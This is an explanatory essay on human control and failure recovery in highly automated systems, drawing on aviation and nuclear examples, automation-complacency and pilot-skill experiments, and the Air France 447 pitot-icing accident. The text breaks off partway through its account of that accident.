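# Meaningful human control and recovery from failures in highly automated systems

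## Recovery, integration and human control: the terms

Recovery from failure is the return of a system, such as an aircraft, ship, car or power plant, to a safe state after one of its parts has stopped working or begun to give false output. In older machines, the people at the controls did most of this work. In highly automated machines, software does much of it, and people step in when the software cannot cope or is itself the problem. Meaningful human control is the demand, made by campaigners, lawyers and engineers, that people have enough understanding of such a system, and enough time and power over it, to control its behaviour and be responsible for it. The two subjects overlap when a part fails and someone has to correct the failure before it does harm.

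### One blocked sensor in two aircraft

A **component failure** occurs when a part, such as a sensor, computer, valve, wire or power supply, stops doing its job or gives false output. A blocked pitot tube on an aircraft is one example. The tube is a forward-facing probe that takes in the pressure of the oncoming air, while openings in the fuselage, called static ports, supply the pressure of the undisturbed air. The difference between the two pressures gives the airspeed. Ice, insects or dirt can block any of these openings, and the resulting false reading may look normal. If the probe, its drain hole and the static ports are all blocked, the indicated airspeed stays constant whatever the aircraft does, according to the aviation reference article *Unreliable Airspeed Indications*.

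Suppose the captain's and copilot's speed dials each have their own probe, and nothing else on the aircraft uses either reading. If the captain's probe ices over, only the captain's dial will be wrong. The copilot's dial, the engines and the control surfaces will work as before. The pilots have to notice that the dials disagree and work out which one to believe, but they can hold a known nose angle and engine power while they decide.

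Several computers may use the captain's reading. An air data computer turns the pressures into a speed and passes it to the autopilot, the automatic throttle, the stall and overspeed warnings and the flight-control software. The same plug of ice can disturb all of them at once. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigation branch, examined a case of this kind on a Boeing 747 that left London for Phoenix on 9 June 2019. At the top of the climb, unreliable speed indications set off both overspeed and stall warnings, so the crew had signs of flying too fast and too slowly. They recovered, but carried out an unnecessary stall procedure as well as the one for unreliable airspeed. Investigators suspected the right-hand air data computer but could not reproduce the fault.

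The two imagined aircraft differ in their **integration**, the degree to which a system's functions share sensors, computers, power or data and affect one another without a person between them. Even simple aircraft have some integration. A blocked static port alone freezes the altimeter, holds the climb indicator at zero, and makes the airspeed indicator read too low in a climb and too high in a descent.

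Shared data also allows **fault tolerance**, which is recovery by the machine itself through spare parts, cross-checks or automatic switching. For example, computers with three speed readings can compare them, discard the odd one and carry on. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues), the standard glossary of the field, warns that a system that compensates for faults without reporting them can hide the gradual loss of its spares. A crew may then be flying on the last good sensor without knowing it. *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Dugan and Trivedi, 1989) found in its models that treating every detected error as temporary could make the system less reliable.

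Comparing three sensors works only if they fail separately. A **common-cause failure** is one cause that disables several parts meant to back each other up, as when ice blocks two probes together and the comparison rejects the one correct reading. A neglected inspection may also leave every probe on the aircraft in the same condition. CASA's *Erroneous air data indications*, a bulletin from the Australian aviation regulator, concerns an MD-11 freighter accident at Subic Bay in the Philippines in October 1999, in which blocked drain holes in the pitot probes produced false air data. Boeing afterwards limited the interval between inspections of the holes to 650 flight hours. Using identical software in every channel can also lead to common-cause failure. Avižienis and colleagues note that identical channels suit hardware that fails independently, but reproducible design faults call for channels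 with different designs.

When the computers can no longer determine which reading is right, they may stop performing some of their functions. **Reversion** is when an automated system detects a fault and switches to a simpler mode with fewer protections. On an airliner, the autopilot can disconnect and the controls can respond differently while the pilots also doubt their instruments.

### Four steps and a time limit

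**Recoverability** is the chance that, after a given failure, the system is returned to a safe state in the time available. Either the machine or people may do this, and the two chances need separate names and evidence. People can recover the system only if they notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, have the means to act on it, and act in time.

Nuclear engineers use a similar division. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, a 2025 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, divides an operator's main work into monitoring and detection, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation. Its evidence suggests that assessment matters most. In one set of simulator experiments from 1991, 70 per cent of crews' errors were errors of diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis is especially damaging because it is hard to correct. An operator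 who understands the plant but presses the wrong button will probably see the plant respond oddly and try again, while one who has misread the plant's state, for example because sensors failed, may take many wrong actions in a row because each seems sensible.

Having the means to act should be a separate step because automation can take those means away. A pilot may know exactly what is wrong but have no switch that removes the faulty computer from control, or may be able to remove it only by also losing functions the aircraft needs.

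The steps use up time, which gives a condition for recovery by people:

*time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time available*

The time available for recovery is counted from the moment the part fails, so a warning that sounds 30 seconds later leaves the crew 30 seconds less. Time to act includes the machine's own response, such as the seconds an engine takes to build up thrust. In an invented example, a crew needs 20 seconds to notice a fault, 45 to diagnose it and 15 to correct it, 80 in all. At cruising height, where they have three minutes, that is fast enough. Close to the ground, where they have 40 seconds, they would only just meet the deadline even if they halved the time for every step. The order of the steps can also vary. Pilots who hold a safe nose angle and power before they know which instrument has failed lengthen the time available.

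Regulators have used versions of this comparison for decades to decide what to leave to people. NRC's *Item B-17*, which the Commission identified in 1978, concerned a time criterion for operator actions and therefore when a plant must act automatically. In some reactors, operators had to switch the emergency cooling system by hand after a pipe broke, and the time they had depended on the size of the break. According to GlobalSpec's summary, a later American standard sets the time requirements an operator action must meet before a safety analysis may count on it. For manual actions during fires, NRC guidance also calls for timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the actions as far as they can, which is much more demanding than assuming that someone will follow a written procedure.

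### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

The American sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument that operators will be unable to control some systems. He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it as *Normal Accidents* in 1984. Perrow concluded that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarizes **interactive complexity** as the potential for unplanned and unexpected interactions between components, which produce sequences of events that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. **Tight coupling** is Perrow's term for processes in which one event follows another too fast, or too rigidly, for anyone to step in. In terms of the time condition, interactive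 complexity lengthens diagnosis and tight coupling shortens the time available.

Summaries of tight coupling define it differently. Dulac and colleagues define it by how closely the parts depend on one another. PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, defines it by whether a process must finish within a certain period once it has started. Integration already means close dependence, but close dependence and time pressure can each occur without the other. Several functions may share a sensor whose failure leaves ten minutes to respond, while the failure of an independent brake may leave one second. Whether integration makes systems more tightly coupled in the time-based sense therefore has to be learned from cases.

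Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's diagnosis but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, the addition of spare parts and safety devices. Redundancy does add complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also remove hazards or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with few links between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. This answers the claim of inevitability well enough. Dulac and colleagues also claim that simpler and looser designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but this is an empirical claim and need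 not hold equally for every machine.

### Recoverability, reliability and reversibility

**Reliability** concerns how rarely things fail. Recoverability concerns what happens once they have failed, so a part can be highly reliable and its rare failures hopeless. The two combine in a simple formula:

*unrecovered failures = failure rate × (1 − chance of recovery)*

If a fleet suffers 100 failures of some kind in a year and the chance of recovery is 95 per cent, about five go unrecovered. The chance of recovery differs between kinds of failure, so the total for a whole aircraft or ship is found by calculating the unrecovered failures of each kind and adding them up. An average recovery rate that combines failures as different as burnt-out display lamps and jammed rudders means very little.

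The engineering term for the machine's part in recovery is "coverage", which Avižienis and colleagues define as the probability that a fault-tolerance technique works, given that the fault has occurred. People usually have to deal with the failures the machine cannot handle. If the machine handles 90 of the 100 failures by itself and the crew corrects half of the remaining ten, the combined chance of recovery is again 95 per cent, although the crew's own chance is only 50 per cent. Those ten are likely to be harder, because the designers did not foresee them or the cross-checks could not resolve them, so the crew's success with easy faults is a poor guide to its success with these.

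The chance that people will recover from a failure is likewise the product of the chances of completing each step, given the steps before it. If each of four steps has a 90 per cent chance, the overall chance is about 66 per cent. Improving one step, for example with a louder alarm, cannot raise the overall chance above the product of the other three, which here is about 73 per cent.

The formula leaves out accidents in which nothing breaks. Dulac and colleagues point out that components can all work as designed and still interact unsafely.

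**Reversibility** is the degree to which harm can be undone after it has happened. If a car brakes to a stop for a nonexistent obstacle on an empty road, it loses a minute that it can make up later. If another car hits it from behind, repairing the sensor won't undo any injuries. Recovery has to happen before harm becomes irreversible, so that point often determines how much time is available.

### From controlling to supervising

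Automation changed what operators do long before it could replace them. *The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation*, a UK government article of 2019, traces this change through control, information and management automation. Early autopilots and automatic throttles took over the continuous small corrections that tire a pilot on long flights. Later systems gathered and displayed information, and later still they managed the flight itself. In the resulting job, which engineers call supervisory control, a person sets goals and watches while a computer makes the moment-to-moment corrections. The person must also find faults in a process they are not running themselves. An operator who has been monitoring and has lost track of what the system is doing is **out of the loop**, and may be in that state when a **takeover**, the passage of control from automation to a person, becomes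 necessary. The same article describes the loss of an Aeroflot Airbus A310 in 1994 in which, by its account, no part had failed. One of the captain's children, whom he had allowed into a pilot's seat, pressed on the control column against the autopilot for 30 seconds. The flight computer then switched the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, to manual control while it kept the other controls. Only a silent light marked the change. The pilots, who had trained on aircraft with audible warnings, apparently missed it and did not know they had control of the ailerons. The aircraft stalled and later crashed.

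### Where the phrase "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in the debate over autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch says became international in 2013. In March of that year, a British defence minister promised that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on data from its own sensors, and had said this could be legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper from the British campaign group Article 36, replied that "human control" means little until it is defined, since a person will always have set some parameters of the mission. It called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. Under its proposal, the operator and the planners should have adequate information about the target, the surroundings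 and the likely effects, and a person should start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack should be accountable for the outcome. The paper argued that control stops being meaningful once a weapon makes several attacks that each need separate, timely consideration.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before it was clearly defined. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Moyes (2016) developed the idea for a UN meeting of experts in Geneva. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were using the phrase without the words "over individual attacks", so that it could mean control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each use. Philosophers and lawyers have since proposed stricter accounts. In *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues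 apply the phrase to road, sea, rail and air transport. They want humans to remain in control of the relevant decisions and responsible for them, but accept that the responsible human may be the designer or the manufacturer.

Article 36 was writing about weapons, where a person decides whether a harmful act should begin and can normally prevent it by doing nothing. In transport, when a speed sensor fails in flight, the dangerous process is already running and will continue if the person does nothing. The requirements for information and accountability apply to this case with little change, but the requirement for a positive action does not. Instead, the person needs working controls and enough time to use them.

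## Experiments on people who must notice and correct automation failures

Working controls and enough time are of little use to an operator who has lost the skill to use them or doesn't know what the machine has been doing. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation tends to put operators in that position. The paper dealt mainly with process industries, with some examples from the flight deck, and reported no experiment of its own. Other researchers have since tested several steps in its argument, and the results support some of them better than others.

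### Why automation leaves people the hardest work

The argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support. The designer's own mistakes also stay in the system. The operator's main remaining job is to watch the automation and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

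Taking over requires manual skill. Experienced process operators can move a plant to a new setting with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make the process oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the plant's response, because an odd reading could result from a fault or from a clumsy correction. Because the process is already going wrong and requires unusual actions, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is likely to have neither.

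Taking over also requires two sorts of knowledge. One is a general understanding of how the plant behaves. People acquire it by controlling the plant and seeing the results, and the less they use it, the harder it is to recall. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. The other is knowledge of what the plant is doing at the moment. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. An operator responding to an alarm has had no such period, and must either act on very little information or spend time finding out more. Automation therefore lengthens the diagnosis in the time condition for recovery.

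Bainbridge thought monitoring was in some respects impossible, even though it looks easier. Studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty arises when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and from more variables, because the person cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis the operator should overrule it.

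Automation may also hide a fault. A controller that compensates for a slow leak or a drifting valve keeps the readings normal until it can compensate no further, and by then the problem may be beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than degrade gracefully as people do.

Her recommendations depended on the time available to respond, and she did not conclude that people should do more by hand everywhere. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. Where operators can leave the process alone for several minutes, they can work out what is happening and shut it down themselves. With less time than that, heavily practised responses may give them longer to act, provided they rehearse often in a realistic simulator. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she considered a reliable automatic response necessary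 whatever it costs. If designers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

She also pointed out problems with her own remedies. Instructors cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of. Written procedures cannot cover every case, so employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions do not cover. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend this criticism to the main approaches of their whole field, which are training, procedures, design and automation. Like Bainbridge, they use "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem worse.

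Some of the evidence Bainbridge reviewed shows that automation can free people's attention for dealing with a failure as well as reduce it. In one set of results, people controlled a single process better by hand, but they did better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because they no longer had to fly it by hand.

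### Noticing a failure while doing something else

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known test of monitoring. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed at a constant high or low level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

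After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its misses than participants whose routine had changing reliability. The researchers called this complacency. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

This second result suggests that people did badly because they had other work and could leave the monitoring to an automated routine whose behaviour had settled into a pattern. Dividing attention this way is fairly sensible most of the time, but it leads people to miss the automation's failures. If they had been unable to watch a quiet display, they should also have done badly when monitoring was their only task. The sessions lasted only half an hour, however, so the experiment does not show what happens over an eight-hour shift and does not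 refute Bainbridge's claim about long watches.

In earlier experiments by Wickens and Kessel, operators detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one, according to Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a retrospective that borrows Bainbridge's title. This is compatible with the previous finding if the kind of manual work matters more than the amount. Someone steering a process by hand has to look at its readings and feels its responses change, whereas managing fuel draws the eyes away from the gauges that the automation monitors. Bainbridge had expected this, and thought manual operators might be as poor as people monitoring automation at noticing changes in readings they did not need for control.

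Being out of the loop also seems to slow people's decisions once they have noticed a failure. In an experiment on a navigation task, an expert system (a program that applies stored rules to make or recommend decisions) did some of the work and then failed. People with poor situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening and what would happen next, took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The delay was smaller when they had kept more control over the task. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people under automation had received information passively instead of working with it. A person may therefore look at all the right displays and still be slow to decide.

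*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, gives little reason to expect professionals to do better than volunteers. It reports that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The same is true of automation bias, the tendency to miss problems that a decision aid has not flagged or to follow its incorrect advice. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. A second pilot is therefore a weaker safeguard than if the two pilots' attention failed independently.

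### What airline pilots forget

Bainbridge's claim about skills has had a more mixed reception. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator at NASA. The pilots had an average of 17,844 flying hours. All of them had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off. None still practised navigating by radio beacon, the method that flight computers had replaced.

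The researchers tested hand-flying by having the pilots follow a programmed route with the autopilot on, by hand with some automatic help, and by hand with almost none. The help was automatic throttles and a flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went fully off the scale of a course indicator. On arrival, pilots missed 4 of 48 speed assignments with the autopilot, 11 of 48 by hand with some help and 7 of 48 by hand with almost none. These differences were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the pilots had kept their instrument-scanning and control skills reasonably well, though some decay might merit practice.

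The only significant difference was in the missed approach, the busy phase in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. Pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when flying by hand with some automatic help, but only 2 of 32 with almost no help. A loss of manual flying skill cannot explain this, because pilots made fewer errors in the condition that required more manual flying. Casner and colleagues suggested that similar speed errors during arrival might be caused by the automatic throttles, or by pilots' understanding of them, when the autopilot is off. If that is right, flying with part of the automation on can be harder than flying without it. This matters when a failure disables some of an aircraft's automatic functions and leaves others running.

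Pilots had more trouble with the mental work. Without the flight computer, all but one could tune a radio beacon, but they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they hand-flew the programmed route on arrival, their altitude misses averaged between 700 and 1,000 feet. Poor handling alone is unlikely to cause an error of more than 4,000 feet, so an error that large suggests that the pilot lost track of the next step in the procedure.

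The researchers also put errors into one pilot's heading indicator and altimeter, then blocked the pressure system so that every airspeed reading in the cockpit was consistently wrong. They had secretly disabled the warnings that normally signal these failures. Pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with navigating and recognizing failed instruments than with hand-flying. This agrees with a much older experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots had retained their control skills well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had declined significantly.

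Casner and colleagues offered mind wandering as a possible explanation. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20.0 per cent of the time on autopilot, 11.7 per cent when flying by hand with some help and 6.9 per cent when flying by hand with almost no help. Pilots' performance on the mental tasks was associated with how much their minds wandered when the automation was on. This fits the view that supervising attentively maintains the skills, but the evidence is only suggestive because the study had 16 pilots and no record of how well each had navigated ten years before.

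In a larger study, *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), 57 Airbus pilots with contrasting levels of practice and training flew a 45-minute approach and landing on raw instrument data. Practice and training had a significant effect. This does not necessarily contradict the NASA result, because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter operationally, and only two of their pilots practised without any aids, so they had little chance of detecting a benefit from such practice. Together, the studies suggest that long-serving pilots can usually still fly by hand, though less precisely than if they had practised. The evidence supports Bainbridge's claims about knowledge better than her claims about manual skill, at least for people who first learned the manual skill thoroughly.

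### Ten crews and a fuel leak

Unlike the experiments above, *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014) followed crews through a long failure that they had to work out for themselves. Twenty working Airbus A330 pilots, in ten crews of two, flew a simulated Atlantic crossing at NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory. The autopilot worked throughout, so "manual control" here means managing the fuel by hand, a job the A330 normally does almost entirely by itself.

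The researchers designed the scenario to mislead the crews. One of the two fuel-control computers was already out of use at departure, which the rules allowed, and a harmless hydraulic fault served as a distraction. In flight, the crew lost automatic fuel management altogether. A leak of 1.5 kilograms a second, or 900 kilograms every ten minutes, lay behind that failure and was hard to locate among the aircraft's many tanks and pipes. Each simulation ended when the crew had run out of diagnostic ideas and announced a plan to divert. The researchers then calculated how much fuel the crew would have had on landing.

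| Measure | Best crew | Midpoint of the ten | Worst crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel left on arrival | 4,470 kg | 3,171 kg | 500 kg short |
| Share of leakable fuel lost | 41% | 65.5% | 94% |
| Fuel burned per nautical mile | 7.6 kg | 10.6 kg | 13.7 kg |
| Distance flown beyond the minimum | 6% | 33% | 49% |

The researchers ranked the crews separately on each measure, so the best crew in one row may not be the best in another. Nine of the ten crews would have arrived with some fuel, but two of those would have had only about 400 and 500 kilograms left, enough for roughly 40 to 50 nautical miles at the midpoint burn rate. All the pilots held the same qualification for the aircraft.

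When the researchers began scoring, the crews already had enough information to decide to divert without knowing what was wrong, but half of them flew at least 35 per cent further than necessary. Some waited for more warnings, reset the computers repeatedly or assumed that the problem would fix itself. Others blamed the computer for everything, which in this scenario could make them miss a real leak. Mohrmann and colleagues also saw what they called checklist bias, in which crews trusted the procedure to resolve the failure and made the failure harder to understand by changing the aircraft's configuration as they followed the steps. The more successful crews had some general understanding of how fuel systems work and knew the checklists' limits. Bainbridge had made much the same complaint about training people to follow instructions.

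The study had no comparison group of crews with a simpler fuel system, so it shows how widely crews differ but not whether automation made their performance worse. Its explanation of why they differed is also fairly weak. The researchers ranked the crews and treated the behaviour that distinguished each crew from the next as the likely cause of the better or worse result. They classified behaviour without looking at the scores, which guards against one kind of bias, but two adjacent crews in a ranking of ten can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the outcome. This method can't support the claim that poor awareness of the automation "directly results in poorer decisions".

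### More automation, better routine work, worse recovery

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis that pools data from 18 experiments, so it can show whether a pattern holds beyond one laboratory's task. It compares the experiments by "degree of automation", which depends on which stage of the work the machine takes on and how much of that stage it does. The stages run from gathering information, through analysing it and choosing an action, to carrying the action out. A system that highlights a faulty pump has a low degree of automation, while one that chooses and applies the remedy has a high degree.

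In the pooled results, as the degree of automation rose, people and machines together performed better in routine work and the people had less to do. But performance when the automation failed got worse, and so did people's awareness of the situation. Bainbridge had predicted roughly this pattern.

The trade-off does not settle whether more automation makes a system safer, because the meta-analysis does not cover how many failures a given design will have. Suppose a lightly automated machine has 20 failures a year and its operators correct 90 per cent of them, leaving two uncorrected. If a more automated version has only four failures a year and its operators correct half, two still go uncorrected, even though the operators are much worse at recovery.

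Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic objection. In a reply to David Kaber, another researcher on automation and human performance, they accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their 18 experiments by reasonable criteria, but they doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. Like Perrow, they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just degree, so their behaviour is essentially unpredictable. They would rather study complex workplaces directly and draw design principles from what they find.

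This is a good reason not to apply a figure from a laboratory task to a control room. It is less clear whether it also undermines the direction of the result. The case for complacency rests on how people divide their attention, and there is no obvious reason why this would not also apply in a control room. But professional operators have alarms, colleagues and years of training, any of which might cancel the effect. The two simulator studies of airline crews do not settle this. The NASA study varied the amount of automation but did not compare recovery from the same failure at each level, and the NLR study did not vary it. The objection also limits what its supporters can claim, because if complex systems are so unpredictable, we could learn little about other control rooms from one in which more automation did no harm.

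Another problem is that these experiments count very different events as "automation failure". In the complacency experiment, a monitoring routine missed a malfunction and everything else kept working, so the person only had to spot it. In the navigation experiment, people lost a source of decisions and had to make their own. The A330 crews lost automatic fuel management while a separate leak continued, and had to work out that there were two problems. Averaging over these events could hide a large effect on diagnosis and a small one on detection, or the reverse. The average also leaves out cases where automation keeps running but does the wrong thing, and the person must first stop it.

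Recent work has not changed this picture much. Johnson (2025) treats the trade-off as clear and discusses ways to soften it, but cites earlier evidence rather than replicating it. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings on cars. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Studies also disagree about how often drivers look away from the road. Results from one kind of machine evidently need checking before anyone applies them to another.

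One proposed compromise is to let the machine do some of the work while the person stays involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored such intermediate levels in a simulated control task. The navigation experiment supports the idea, since people who kept more control lost less awareness, but the 747 pilots' speed errors suggest that not every division of work is effective. Making the automation less consistent so that people watch it more closely would be a worse idea, although the complacency experiment might seem to support it. Bainbridge warned that operators would not trust a system whose designers had artificially raised its failure rate.

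### From half an hour in a laboratory to a rare failure

Parasuraman and colleagues changed only the pattern of the automation's reliability, so they could attribute the difference in detection to that change. Accident investigators cannot isolate a cause this way, because they cannot rerun a flight with different automation. The experiments therefore provide reasonable grounds for thinking that automation can make people slower to notice and diagnose a failure.

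These experiments are much worse at estimating the chance of recovery from a particular failure in service, partly because their samples are small. Nine of the ten NLR crews would have landed with fuel, but the 95 per cent confidence interval around that result runs from about 55 per cent to more than 99 per cent. The result also comes from a single scenario, which the researchers had designed to be confusing. Telling a recovery rate of 99 per cent from one of 99.9 per cent would take hundreds or thousands of trials, and no one runs that many with professional pilots in a full simulator.

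Participants in experiments are also more likely to expect a failure. A complacency experiment has to include repeated failures within a few sessions to have something to measure, whereas an airline pilot may go years without seeing the failure in question. Even when experimenters conceal their purpose, as those at NLR did by inviting pilots to an "observation study", pilots in a simulator have good reason to suspect that something will go wrong. People in real operations are probably slower to notice a first failure than these participants were.

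Other differences have the opposite effect and tend to make failures harder to notice or correct in experiments than in real flights. Casner and colleagues switched off the warnings that normally announce an instrument failure, and told the pilots that their copilot would carry out tasks but would not point out problems or suggest solutions. A real crew would usually have both kinds of help. Volunteers at a personal computer also lack professionals' training and fear of consequences, although fear can narrow attention as well as sharpen it. Because the differences between experiments and real flights work in both directions and nobody has measured their sizes, there is no general way to convert a laboratory detection rate into a rate for real flights.

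## Air France 447: automation that handed a sensor failure to the crew

On 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Early on 1 June, over the Atlantic, it lost its airspeed readings, probably because ice crystals had blocked its pitot probes. The autopilot disconnected. Four minutes and 23 seconds later, the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board. Searchers raised the flight recorders from the ocean floor almost two years later. In its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, used the recorders' data to reconstruct most of what the pilots saw and did.

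The probes cleared within about a minute. By then the aircraft was entering a stall, which would not end by itself, and the crew never recovered from it. A stall occurs when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes so large that the wing loses much of its lift. To recover, a pilot has to reduce that angle, usually by lowering the nose.

### A short fault and a lasting reversion

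The A330 has three pitot probes, each with its own heating control and air data computer. One set serves the captain's display, one the copilot's and one the standby instruments. This guards against a broken heater or a faulty computer, but ice crystals can reach all three probes together. Most bounce off the outside of a probe, so nothing visible builds up, but some enter the tube. If they arrive faster than the heater and drain holes can clear them, they form a plug and the measured speed falls. The plug disappears once the air holds fewer crystals, generally after a minute or two. The BEA found no malfunction in the computers that controlled the heating. The probes probably suffered a common-cause failure, in which the air held more ice than any of them could clear.

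The flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three airspeed readings. They can ignore one odd reading and keep working, but if the other two then disagree, they discard those as well. They also react when the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in a second. On this flight, the captain's and copilot's readings began to fall within about a second of each other. The first drop in the captain's reading lasted less than a second but was enough to disconnect the autopilot and change the way the controls worked. The automatic throttle disconnected a few seconds later.

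Airbus calls the two modes of control normal law and alternate law. In normal law the aircraft has **envelope protection**, flight-control software that stops or corrects commands that, by its calculations, would take the aircraft outside safe limits. A pilot can hold the sidestick fully back and the computers will still keep the wing below its stalling angle. In alternate law the same movement can stall the aircraft, and the pilots get only a warning. The A330 stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight, although the fault in the airspeed readings had lasted only about a minute. There is a case for this caution, since sensors that have just given false readings are a poor basis for overruling a pilot.

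### From lost speeds to a stall

The captain had gone to rest eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 807 hours on the type. The other was 37 and had 4,479.

| Time after disconnection | Speed readings | Aircraft | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 seconds | False or unsteady | Near 35,000 feet, nose rising | Sounds briefly, twice |
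| 31 seconds | Left display correct again, 223 knots | About 37,000 feet, climbing | Silent |
| 46 seconds | Left correct, standby still false | About 37,500 feet, climbing | Starts, and lasts 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute | All three agree, 185 knots | Close to its peak of 38,000 feet | Sounding |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | All invalid | About 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet a minute | Stops |
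| 4 minutes 23 seconds | | Hits the sea | On and off until then |

The pilots noticed the failure quickly. The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls at once, and 11 seconds after the disconnection the pilot monitoring said "we've lost the speeds" and then "alternate law protections". Draeger (2023), in *The Autopilot Problem*, claims that the pilots did not know they had lost stall protection. The remark about alternate law makes this doubtful for the pilot monitoring, but it does not show that the pilot flying understood it.

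As the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The pilot flying moved the sidestick almost from stop to stop to level the wings, and also pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within ten seconds. These movements look like the effect of **startle**, an involuntary reaction to a sudden event, which can interfere with careful thought. Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the brittleness problem*, notes that the reasoning people need to understand an unfamiliar situation often decays quickly under stress. Startle is a reasonable guess, but a sidestick recording can't confirm it. The pilot may also have been struggling with unfamiliar controls, because in this form of alternate law the stick acts directly on the ailerons.

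When the BEA simulated roughly the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left but its height and nose angle changed little, so the weather did not cause the climb.

The manuals already contained a procedure for unreliable airspeed. The crew should have switched off the automatic systems, including the flight directors, then held the nose about 5 degrees up and set a known thrust. The cockpit's central fault display, which has room for seven lines of messages, listed mainly the consequences of the failure, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust. The display proposes what to do for most faults, but not for unreliable airspeed, so the pilots had to recognize for themselves that they needed the procedure. The monitoring pilot read out the messages in a disorganized way, and the crew never connected the lost speed readings with the procedure.

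Several other displays misled them or left out what they needed:

- The computers correct the measured altitude according to speed, so the false drop in speed made the indicated altitude fall by 300 feet or more. This could have prompted a small pull on the stick, but hardly a climb of 3,000 feet.
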